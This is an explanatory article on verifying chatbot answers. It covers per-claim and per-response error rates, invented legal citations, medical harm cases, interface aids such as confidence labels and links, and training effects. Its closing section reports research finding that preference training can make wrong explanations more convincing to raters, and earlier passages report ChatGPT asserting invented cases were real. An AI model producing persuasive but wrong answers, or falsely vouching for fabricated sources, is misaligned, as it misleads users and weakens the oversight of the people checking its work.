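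Someone who checks a chatbot's answer by pasting its sentence into a search engine may find mainly pages that agree with it. The risk is greatest when the chatbot took its error from the web, as with the invented hot-dog-eating championship, because the search may lead back to the same source. A number that the chatbot made up is less likely to appear elsewhere. A more neutral search, such as "ibuprofen blood pressure tablets", is more likely to find sources that disagree.

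Searching isn't harmful overall if most claims are true. In the fifth experiment, searching raised belief in true articles by 15 points and in false ones by 10.7. If 90 out of 100 articles were true, it would add about 13 or 14 correct beliefs and one mistaken one. But some other experiments found little or no gain for true articles, and a person who searches because an answer looks suspicious is more likely to be checking a false claim.

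Searching had the opposite effect in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, where 104 people watched misleading videos and then looked for information online. Their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They were already sceptical before they searched, and reliable information may be easier to find about a video's claims than about a new article's. The topic alone can't explain the difference, because one of Aslett and colleagues' experiments was also about COVID-19.

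These results mean that the checking rule should also subtract the expected loss from searches that lead someone to reject a true claim or become more confident in a false one. A user checking a claim about ibuprofen can reduce that loss by going straight to the NHS or a pharmacist instead of trusting whatever a search engine returns.

### When a search finds nothing

How much an empty search should worry a user depends on how likely it was to find something. Write p for the chance that the claim was wrong before the search, and s for the chance that the search would have found support if the claim were true. If a search never finds support for a false claim, then after an empty search:

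chance the claim is wrong = p / (p + (1 − p) × (1 − s))

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a study cited by a chatbot doesn't exist. If the chatbot gave the exact title, a search might have a 90% chance of finding the study if it exists, so finding nothing raises the chance that it doesn't exist to 71%. If the chatbot gave only the year and the number of patients, the search might have a 10% chance of finding a real study, and finding nothing raises the chance that it doesn't exist to just 22%. A badly chosen search term, such as the academic's "mind perception theory", also makes a search less likely to find a real study.

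Whether people reason like this is largely unknown. The nearest evidence comes from a question in *The Decision to Verify* about which investment firm had committed $5 billion to a fund for India in 2025. No firm had, but the chatbot answered BlackRock. People visited about 2.5 pages on average, within the range for the other questions (2.1 to 2.6), so they didn't search unusually long for the missing deal. They were less confident in their answers than on any other question (7.0 out of 10, compared with 7.5 to 8.0), and their accuracy was low.

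The test is imperfect because a search returned similar investments from other years or for other amounts, and people could have mistaken one of them for the deal in the question. The options also included "None", which would have suggested that the deal might not exist. A chatbot user who gets the answer "BlackRock" sees no such list of options.

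## What happens when answers are used unchecked

Someone who uses an answer without checking it accepts every claim in it, so a small error rate per claim can become a large one per answer. If an answer has n claims, each with the same chance p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, then:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, an answer with 12 claims has a 31% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.97¹²), and a report with 40 claims has a 70% chance.

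Errors may cluster in the same answers, though, because one mistake can cause others. For example, a chatbot that confuses two people with the same name may get every date and job in a biography wrong. For a given error rate, clustering reduces the number of faulty answers. A hundred answers with 12 claims each contain 1,200 claims. If 3% are wrong, the 36 errors could be spread across 36 answers or all fall in three.

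### OpenAI's error rates per claim and per response

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes error rates in its system cards, the reports on safety tests that accompany new models. For the GPT-5 card in August 2025, OpenAI ran four models with web browsing on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. It then used an LLM with web access to check the responses for major and minor errors.

The first three columns below come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in that card. The last column is calculated with the formula above. For gpt-5-thinking, 7.2 correct claims per response and a 4.5% error rate imply about 7.5 claims in total.

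| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

The formula predicts three to six times as many faulty responses as OpenAI reported. The claim rate includes minor errors, while the response rate includes only major ones, so this gap doesn't show that errors cluster heavily.

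Many of gpt-5-thinking's errors must be minor, because clustering alone can't plausibly explain the gap. A hundred of its responses would contain about 34 wrong claims, but only about five responses would have a major error. If all 34 errors were major, those five responses would have about seven wrong claims each, which is nearly every claim in a response of average length.

The figures can be explained without any clustering of errors. If about one in seven of gpt-5-thinking's errors were major, and the errors were independent, about 4.8% of its responses would contain a major error. For the other three models, about one in five errors would need to be major to match their figures. Differences in response length also widen the gap, because an average of 7.5 claims per response could come from a mix of very short and very long responses, with most of the errors in the long ones.

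The judge is another source of uncertainty. People who assessed the same claims disagreed with it on 25% of them, far more than the 4.5% to 12.9% that the judge marked wrong. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the judge tended to catch real errors that people had missed. The ranking of the models is therefore fairly believable, but the exact error rates are less certain.

### Newer models and longer answers

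GPT-5.2 Thinking, released in December 2025, did better. According to EliteContentMarketer's *AI Hallucination Rate 2026*, a marketing site's collection of statistics, the charts in the model's system card show these rates:

| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Without browsing | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| With browsing | 0.8% | 5.8% |

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines the claim rate and the response rate as before, with only major errors counting towards the response rate. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said the claim rates are much lower because most responses contain many claims, and advised users to double-check anything critical.

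People can easily mistake an error rate per response for an error rate per claim. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post, repeats a news report that the model "averages 10.9% hallucinations" without mentioning that this is a share of responses. A reader could conclude that one claim in nine was wrong, when about one in 32 was.

Every faulty response contains at least one wrong claim, so these rates imply that the average response with browsing had at least about seven claims (5.8 / 0.8). The average would be that low only if every error were major and no response had more than one. Neither is likely, so the average was probably higher.

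Figures from different system cards shouldn't be combined. In August 2025, GPT-5 Thinking with browsing had a claim rate of 4.5% and a response rate of 4.8%. The news site Aigazine gives 1.1% and 7.3% for the same model in December. Because the claim rate fell by three quarters while the response rate rose by half, the prompts, the judge or the model version must have changed.

A model's claims can become more accurate while its answers contain errors almost as often. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. (The 23% presumably refers to a drop in wrong claims, because a model that is right more than 81% of the time can't become 23% more likely to be right.) OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. By the formula, an answer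 with ten claims and a 4% error rate per claim has a 34% chance of containing at least one error, and so does an answer with 13 claims and a 3.1% error rate.

OpenAI's later tests don't show how often current models make errors in ordinary use. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) counts responses with any factual error, which fixes the mismatch between the two measures, but the test uses prompts chosen to be hard. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports errors per response, not per claim, and only for conversations that users flagged as containing errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so its error rate in ordinary use is probably lower too.

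### True, false and untested beliefs

OpenAI's chart shows wrong and correct claims but no undecided ones. At the rates found in Saeed and Razniewski's AI-written encyclopedia, a user who accepted a 12-claim answer about a subject with a Wikipedia article would hold about eight beliefs that Wikipedia supports and nearly four that it neither supports nor contradicts. About one such answer in seven would also add a belief that Wikipedia contradicts.

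Niwa and colleagues found a worse mix in their study of questions based on Japanese online rumours. At their rates, a user who believed 12 claims would have about six supported beliefs, one or two false ones, three or four with insufficient evidence, and one that nobody could evaluate.

These beliefs aren't labeled, so the user may be equally confident in all 12 and may later forget that they came from a chatbot. If the user repeats an undecided claim in a report, readers see a person's name on it and have less reason to suspect that nobody checked it.

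### Invented citations in court

Courts provide the longest public record of people using AI text without checking it. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI. EliteContentMarketer reports that the database contained 2,041 decisions by 14 September 2026, including 1,395 from the United States, 217 from Canada and 111 from Australia.

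The count includes some cases in which AI use was only alleged, and it leaves out every invented citation that no court noticed. It also doesn't show how often lawyers make this mistake, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI text. A rising count could reflect wider use of AI or closer checking by judges, as well as more carelessness by lawyers.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a filing that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. When asked, ChatGPT had said the cases were real and could be found on Westlaw, a legal database. A Westlaw search would have shown that they were not there.

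In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in September 2025 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had drafted the brief himself, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and run the result through other AI tools to look for errors, but he didn't read the edited version before filing it. The court declined to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not reported the false citations and apparently hadn't noticed them. Users can't count on somebody else to catch mistakes, even an opponent with good reason to look for them.

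### The Deloitte report

In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte wrote a report on a system of automated welfare penalties for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, under a contract worth about A$440,000. According to the Associated Press, Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, found up to 20 errors in the published report, including academic works that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. He knew at once that something was wrong when he saw a false reference crediting a colleague with a book outside her field.

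In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee for the report. It disclosed in a corrected version that it had used an OpenAI model to help prepare the report. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

If that is right, the invented references did little damage to the advice itself. But they made the report less useful as evidence, because a reader who finds several false references can no longer assume the others are real. The problem went unnoticed until a specialist spotted it, though Deloitte could have found it by looking up the titles.

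Many organisations publish AI-assisted text without routinely checking it. In a 2026 survey of 150 marketers cited by EliteContentMarketer, 54% said fact-checking was part of their quality control for AI content.

### Medical cases

Doctors have described individual patients who came to harm after following a chatbot's advice. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He then spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. He arrived convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and later developed hallucinations.

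The doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't establish exactly what answer he got from ChatGPT. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning.

Looking up the claim might not have protected him, because bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, and a search could have found support for it. He needed to ask whether sodium bromide is safe to eat.

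*Delayed Diagnosis of a Transient Ischemic Attack Caused by ChatGPT* (2024) describes a patient who relied on ChatGPT's mistaken explanation of his symptoms and put off treatment. A transient ischemic attack is a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can be a warning of a stroke.

Case reports like these show that serious harm can happen, but not how often. Doctors are unlikely to publish a report about a patient who took a chatbot's advice and recovered, or one whose chatbot correctly told them to go to hospital.

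### When it is reasonable not to check

For many questions, accepting an answer unchecked is a good decision. Suppose an answer has 12 claims, each with a 3% chance of being wrong, and each error would waste ten minutes. Checking every claim at two minutes each would take 24 minutes and save less than four on average, even if the checks caught every error.

The effect of using unchecked answers also depends on what a person would do without a chatbot, which may be to rely on memory, ask a friend or never look into the question. Suppose someone's guesses on a subject are right 60% of the time and a chatbot's claims are right 97% of the time. If they replace 100 guesses with the chatbot's claims, they end up with 37 more true beliefs, although three of the 100 are still false. In Kim, Liao and colleagues' medical experiment, the break-even accuracy for the AI was about 75%.

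Users can also be entitled to trust the organisation behind a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal awarded a customer C$812.02 in February 2024 after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The chatbot's message linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal nevertheless saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. (The conversation took place in November 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the chatbot may not have used a large language model.)

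A model that is accurate in tests may not help people much in practice. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When tested alone, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used those models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used their usual sources. Some users left out important details, and others failed to pick up correct suggestions. Checking individual claims would not have fixed either problem. The models were from 2024, so newer ones may do better at asking for missing information.

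*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the clinic company Penda Health, reported more encouraging results from 39,849 patient visits to clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians whose software included an AI tool that flagged possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. But the tool reviewed decisions by trained people, who could ignore its warnings. The study is good evidence for using AI as a second opinion, but it provides little evidence about patients who follow a chatbot's advice on their own.

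Not checking is hardest to justify when the user can't judge how much harm a wrong answer could do. The man who ate sodium bromide probably thought he was making a minor change to his diet. A popular chatbot can also give many people the same wrong answer, whereas friends who are wrong tend to be wrong in different ways. The company may therefore have good reason to fix an error even when checking for it isn't worth a single user's time.

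### Choosing one or two checks

What to check first depends on how the user plans to use the answer. Someone who will publish it under their own name should start with the references, since a title search takes seconds and could have exposed the made-up citations in *Mata* and the Deloitte report. With more time, they can open the source their argument depends on most and see whether it supports the claim.

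Error rates can also depend on whether the chatbot searched the web. In a test on biographies, gpt-5-thinking got 1.0% of claims wrong with browsing (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*) and 3.7% without it (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*). Under the formula, a 12-claim biography would have an 11% chance of at least one error with browsing and a 36% chance without it. The error rate on broad concepts was about 1% without browsing. Checking is therefore more useful for details about a particular person from a chatbot that hasn't searched the web than for a general explanation.

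Someone who plans to act on a chatbot's advice should check the specific action it recommends. For the ibuprofen answer, that means calling a pharmacist to ask whether "You should be fine for a day or two" is correct.

With the made-up values from earlier, there is a 63% chance that at least one of four claims is wrong: the rise in blood pressure, the 2019 study, the launch date or the reassurance. This one call lowers that chance only to 61%, but it cuts the expected loss from about 300 minutes to about 100. Ignoring the 2019 study cuts the loss by another 50 minutes and takes no time.

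A user with time for another check could read the NHS page on taking ibuprofen with other medicines, mainly to find warnings that the chatbot left out. Confirming that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure is a minor benefit. If no pharmacist is available, the user should check the NHS page first, because its advice to speak to a doctor before combining the two medicines is already a reason not to act on "You should be fine".

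## Confidence labels, sources and other aids to checking

A chatbot's interface can help users choose what to check, or help them check it faster. Researchers have tested confidence scores, coloured words, links, warnings and buttons that run a check. These aids can change how much people trust answers, how often they check them, and how well they tell right answers from wrong ones.

Greater trust is easy to confuse with a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose people accept 80% of a chatbot's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and an aid raises those figures to 90% and 70%. People now trust the chatbot more, but the gap between the two figures is still 20 points, so they are no better at telling right and wrong answers apart. Their judgments will be more accurate overall if most of the answers are right, and less accurate if most are wrong.

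### What "85% confident" means to users

In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 about mock-ups of a phone chatbot. One mock-up put "85%" under an answer about a medicine's side effects and "30%" under another. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood the number in different ways:

- the chance that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is right
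- how much of the answer comes from the cited source
- a sign that the chatbot has already checked the answer

For an answer with 12 claims, a confidence figure of 85% could mean an 85% chance that every claim is right, or it could mean that 85% of the claims are right, which leaves about two wrong. If it were instead the chance of each claim being right, and errors were independent, the chance that the whole answer is right would be only 14% (0.85¹²).

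The last reading is the most worrying, because one participant who took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had "double-checked" saw no need to check again. Another used the label to decide how much research to do. Several participants switched between readings during their interview. With only eight young participants, the study can't show how common each reading is, but the same label could discourage one user from checking and prompt another to check.

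### Confidence labels and source icons in a large experiment

In June 2025, the same team showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question. The question was how to care for a snake plant, how fast a 2-kilogram block accelerates under a force of 4 newtons, or what dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, to take. Some answers were right. In the wrong ones, the chatbot recommended watering the plant daily, multiplied instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose five times too high.

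Some screenshots had no aid. The others had a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same information in a chat bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". The researchers chose the confidence levels themselves and gave both high and low levels to right and wrong answers alike. The experiment therefore shows how people react to a label, but not whether an accurate label would help them spot errors.

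People rated the accuracy of the answers from 1 to 5. Some saw a confidence level that was unrelated to whether the answer was right. In this group, right answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, the same averages as for high-confidence and low-confidence answers. The confidence level therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

The kind of aid made little difference. The table shows the significant differences in trust before people learned whether the answer was right, measured in standard deviations (0.2 is usually considered small).

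| Higher trust | Lower trust | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Source icons | Percentage | 0.16 |
| Confidence label | Percentage | 0.13 |
| Right answer | Wrong answer | 0.08 |
| Gardening | Maths | 0.11 |
| Gardening | Medical | 0.25 |
| Maths | Medical | 0.15 |

None of the five aids significantly changed how much people trusted the answer, compared with no aid. People who saw sources along with confidence stated in words were the most likely to feel they had enough information to judge the answer, but the difference between them and people who saw the chat bubble was small (0.14).

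The researchers then told people whether the answer was right and asked again. The differences between aids disappeared, and people now rated right answers 1.94 standard deviations above wrong ones. The loss of those differences matters less in ordinary use, because chatbot users normally have to decide without being told whether an answer is right. Trust fell further after a high-confidence label (0.57 points on average, compared with 0.41 after a low-confidence one), though it had also started higher.

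People rated medical answers less accurate (3.60) than answers about gardening (3.73) or maths (3.75), and they still trusted the medical answers less after the reveal. However, they were no better at telling a right dose from a wrong one, so their lower ratings reflected general caution. All the medical answers ended with advice to consult a professional, which could have lowered the ratings.

Warren and colleagues found no significant difference between topics in how high or low confidence labels affected perceived accuracy. For that measure, their test doesn't support their suggestion that the labels had less effect on medical questions.

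The experiment didn't measure checking. Participants saw a static picture, so they couldn't open the sources, and they weren't making a decision that gave them a reason to check.

### Scores for answers, steps and words

Villavicencio and colleagues compared three methods of producing a chatbot's confidence scores in an experiment on medical questions with 192 people. For a score on the whole answer, they prompted the model to state a percentage, which users saw as a red bar. For scores on individual steps, the model split its answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, and gave each a percentage. Users saw these in a diagram.

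The third method uses the probability the model gave each word as it wrote. A long word may consist of several pieces, so the software combines them:

word uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability of the pieces)

If a word has two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its uncertainty is 40% (1 − √(0.9 × 0.4)). The interface gives more uncertain words a darker red background. But uncertainty about a word is different from uncertainty about a fact. "Raise" might get a low probability because "increase" would have fitted just as well.

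Colouring the words increased people's agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so the colours made people trust the AI more but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The diagram of steps didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but it reduced checking. The estimated chance of clicking a link fell from 56% to 32%, and the chance of searching the web fell from 34% to 25%. Most of the lost searches may have been on questions the AI answered correctly, which would make the drop less harmful. With the diagram, people searched on 34% of questions when the AI was wrong and 16% when it was right, whereas people without scores showed no significant difference. The score for the whole answer only made people less confident in their own answers, and none of the three methods improved accuracy.

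### Pointing to doubtful passages

If half the sentences in a long answer have a warning label, the user still has to choose which to check first. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that lists doubtful passages in order of priority, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests a way to check it. They compared it with labels that rated each sentence's support as low, medium or high. Both versions estimated support from signals the model produced while writing.

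The 18 participants, aged 18 to 26, had to prepare long AI answers for a teammate and could make only five checks per answer.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checks on passages without an error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The difference in correct judgements wasn't statistically significant. (Averages of 1.75 and 0.13 aren't possible with 18 people but are with 16, so the researchers may have left two people out.)

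U-Lens was clearly better at directing people to errors, but people still had trouble recognising them. About 97% of the passages they checked with U-Lens contained an error, so calling every passage wrong would have scored about 97%. People scored 72.5%, so they must have failed to confirm the error in about a quarter of their checks, even though the system had pointed them to it.

Highlighting can also draw attention away from unmarked text. Six participants worried that the system broke up their reading or narrowed their attention, and one said they did not read the unmarked text very carefully. The researchers also excluded nearly flawless answers, in which a list of doubtful passages would probably lead to more wasted checks.

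*HoT* (2025) has the model highlight facts in its answer and link them to matching facts in the text it was given. The highlights help people recognise right answers, but they also tend to make wrong answers more convincing.

The researchers had a second model give each highlight a confidence rating. It gave low confidence to 13.8% of highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% in right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, as in their test, and answers have similar numbers of highlights, about 70% of low-confidence highlights will be in wrong answers. If only one answer in ten is wrong, the share falls to about 20%, so most of the warnings will be false alarms.

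In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), participants preferred a design that coloured every phrase by its factuality score. Those who had initially rated a flawed answer as accurate trusted the model less after the colours revealed its errors. But the researchers had written the scores by hand, so the experiment shows what highlighting might do if software could score phrases reliably.

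### Links, explanations and contradictions

The clearest evidence that an aid can help people tell right answers from wrong ones comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In this experiment, 308 Americans answered eight hard factual questions, each with two options, after seeing the answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three links, and some with both or neither. People could open the links but weren't allowed to search the web.

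| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The first gap is negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links did what a checking aid should do, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones.

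Explanations may still be worth keeping if a chatbot is accurate enough. People were most accurate with links alone when half the answers were wrong. If they behaved the same way with a more accurate chatbot, links plus an explanation would give better results than links alone whenever the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time.

Links helped people tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Some of that difference may reflect the kind of person who opens links. Nearly two thirds of the people who opened a link still gave the wrong answer, even though the links led to real and relevant pages.

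An explanation may also make people less likely to look at the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) reports an experiment in which people judged claims and an AI system's verdicts on them, and could easily inspect the evidence. They used the evidence less often when they also had a written explanation, but turned to the evidence when the explanation seemed weak. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), some people ignored explanations when they felt they already knew the topic, and their trust didn't always match the quality of the answer.

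Quoting the relevant passage beside a claim could save users from opening the page and searching it. Warren and colleagues' interviewees liked this idea because the quotation showed exactly which part came from the source, but none of these experiments compared a quoted passage with a plain link. A quotation could also mislead if the next sentence on the page changed its meaning.

Sometimes an answer's own explanation shows that it is wrong. In the Theta experiment, one wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million, or roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

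The researchers suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them. This might help, since most people accepted the answers despite the contradictions. But the experiment included no highlighting and no correct answers that contained contradictions, so it didn't test whether a warning would also make people reject correct answers.

### Disclaimers and buttons

A standard disclaimer that a chatbot can make mistakes seems to have little effect on whether users check its answers. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues showed 1,417 Germans AI search answers about the 2024 European elections, varying features such as disclaimers, cited sources and accuracy. Neither disclaimers nor sources made people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely. People chose to verify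 when they already doubted the answer. These were stated choices in an experiment, so real behaviour could differ.

A button that checks the answer is more promising. *Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, describes an experiment in which 477 people tried an AI health assistant that gave them misinformation. The assistant's style was either more or less conversational. Each style came in four versions: no aid, a small warning icon, an optional button for checking the answer, and a button that people had to click to continue.

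People found a more conversational assistant more credible, apparently because it seemed less mechanical, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). This happened even with blatant falsehoods, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. A warning icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of the participants checked the information when they had the option.

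That rate is high compared with click logs from ordinary chatbot use, but the participants knew they were helping to test a new product. Those who chose to click may also have been more suspicious already. A bigger limitation is that every participant received misinformation, so a button that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful. The experiment therefore shows that checking lowered trust in false answers, but not that it helped people tell true answers from false ones.

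### Showing how a chatbot calculated a number

Some claims come from data the user has given the chatbot. Suppose a shop manager uploads records of visits to a website, and the chatbot reports that 31.3% of South African mobile users abandoned their shopping carts. Law, Li and colleagues built a system that shows where such a number came from (*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, 2026). As the chatbot analyses the data, the system records each step and its result in a table, and the chatbot links each claim to the relevant entries. When the manager hovers over "31.3%", a panel shows that the chatbot selected mobile visits from South Africa, found that 67.3% added an item and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first.

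The researchers tested the panels in two experiments with 90 people each. Participants rated ten statements about shopping data from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). They saw the statements alone, with computer code, or with the panels.

In the first experiment, all ten statements were right. Average ratings were 0.93 with no explanation, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with the panels. The code raised ratings almost as much as the panels did, although 17 of the 30 people who saw it were beginners at coding or had never coded. Some of them probably trusted the statements because they came with an explanation, whether or not they could follow it.

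In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong. For example, one gave the share of visits from email for people aged 45 to 70, but the calculation had included every age group.

| Shown with the statement | Right statements | Wrong statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Code | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Panels | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

The panels produced by far the largest gap, but the researchers had marked the wrong claims and the conflicting data in red, so participants could have given low ratings just by following the colour. In practice, the software would have to find the errors before it could mark them. If it missed one, the user would see a neat list of steps with no warning. The experiment didn't test whether people would notice a missing age filter without the red marks.

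Participants didn't have to open the panels either, so the results don't show how often people would use them. Seeing the errors also affected people's opinion of the chatbot as a whole. On the same scale, they rated its reliability at 0.77 with the panels and 1.80 with code.

### Claims with no evidence

The experiments with right and wrong answers used material whose accuracy the researchers could establish. They don't show how people would react to a claim that a search might neither confirm nor rule out, such as the one in the ibuprofen answer about a 2019 study of 4,200 patients. Each aid could still help somewhat with such a claim.

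A low confidence score would warn the user but wouldn't distinguish a probable error from a lack of evidence. Wording can make that distinction clearer, as with "I can't confirm this information", a phrase used in one of Warren and colleagues' mock-ups. Colouring individual words might flag "4,200" if the model had spread probability across many numbers, but it could miss a number the model had learned wrongly.

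A missing source can warn users to doubt an answer. In the Theta experiment, 29 people said they had gone against the chatbot's answer when it gave no links, and one called missing links a "red flag". But people still agreed with 78% of the wrong answers that had neither links nor an explanation, so many evidently missed or ignored this warning. Users would lose the warning if the chatbot attached a loosely related page to every claim. The chatbot would be less likely to cite irrelevant support by accident if it had to quote a passage, because it would need a sentence that mentioned the study.

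A list of doubtful passages could suggest asking for the study's title. A contradiction warning wouldn't help, because an invented study can be consistent with the rest of the answer. Panels like those of Law and colleagues would work only for claims based on the user's data. If the chatbot added that shoppers disliked the new design, but the data recorded only clicks, the panel would have no calculation to show.

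A button that checks a chatbot's claims would need a separate result for "no evidence found". The Gemini app's "Double-check response" option marks accurate claims in green and dubious ones in red. If a check found no evidence about a claim, green would be wrong, and red could make users think a source had contradicted it.

For a vague claim such as "It is the gentlest painkiller", the most useful aid would flag the vague word and let the user choose which meaning matters to them.

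## How training changes the ease of spotting errors

How easily readers can spot a chatbot's errors depends partly on how the company trained the model. Companies usually try to reduce the number of errors through training, but the errors that remain can be harder to catch.

Suppose a chatbot makes 100 errors, 60 obvious and 40 subtle, and readers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 62 in total. A better version makes 10 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones, and at the same rates readers catch 15 of those 40. The share they catch has fallen from 62% to 38%, although no individual error has become harder to spot. Readers are still better off, because they now miss 25 errors instead of 38.

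Training can also make an error more convincing. If people prefer fluent, confident answers, a model that learns from their preferences may write that way even when it is wrong. Readers could then miss mistakes they would have caught in a clumsier answer.

### A score for how well explanations expose errors

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines error verifiability as how well the explanation given with an answer lets a reader tell whether the answer is correct. The paper points out that a rater's overall accuracy is a poor measure of it. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time without catching a single error.

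Their balanced score prevents this. A rater first judges each answer without its explanation. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether that first verdict was right. They then work out how often raters judge correctly with the explanation in each group, and take the mean of the four figures. A rater who accepts every explained answer would score as follows:

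| Answer | Verdict without the explanation | Accuracy with it, if the rater accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted (a mistake) | 0 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 0 |
| Right | Rejected (a mistake) | 1 |
| Right | Accepted | 1 |

The mean is 0.5 regardless of the model's accuracy. A rater who ignores the explanations and repeats every first verdict also scores 0.5 (0, 1, 0 and 1).

A high score doesn't prove that the explanations helped. A rater who ignored them and worked out every answer from scratch, with an independent 80% chance of judging correctly each time, would score 0.8.

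### Two models at four stages of training

Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through training. Each starts as a base model trained only to predict text. It next learns to imitate example answers, then learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The last stage is the released version. Three small commercial models were the raters.

The table shows Tulu's results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers that the raters caught with the explanation.

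| Stage | Answers right | Balanced score | Errors missed without the explanation | Errors caught without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.4% | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.897 |
| Imitation | 65.9% | 0.854 | 0.717 | 0.872 |
| Preferences | 82.2% | 0.823 | 0.602 | 0.824 |
| Released | 88.2% | 0.839 | 0.656 | 0.830 |

After preference training, the explanations helped raters catch 60% of the errors they had otherwise missed, down from 72%. The researchers suggest that smoother writing removed cues that something was wrong.

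The drop from 0.717 to 0.602 is weak evidence by itself. For the released Tulu model, the paper's tables list three different values for the same group on GSM8K (0.656, 0.506 and 0.424), so the figure can vary by more than the drop. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the equivalent figure rose slightly, from 0.286 to 0.299.

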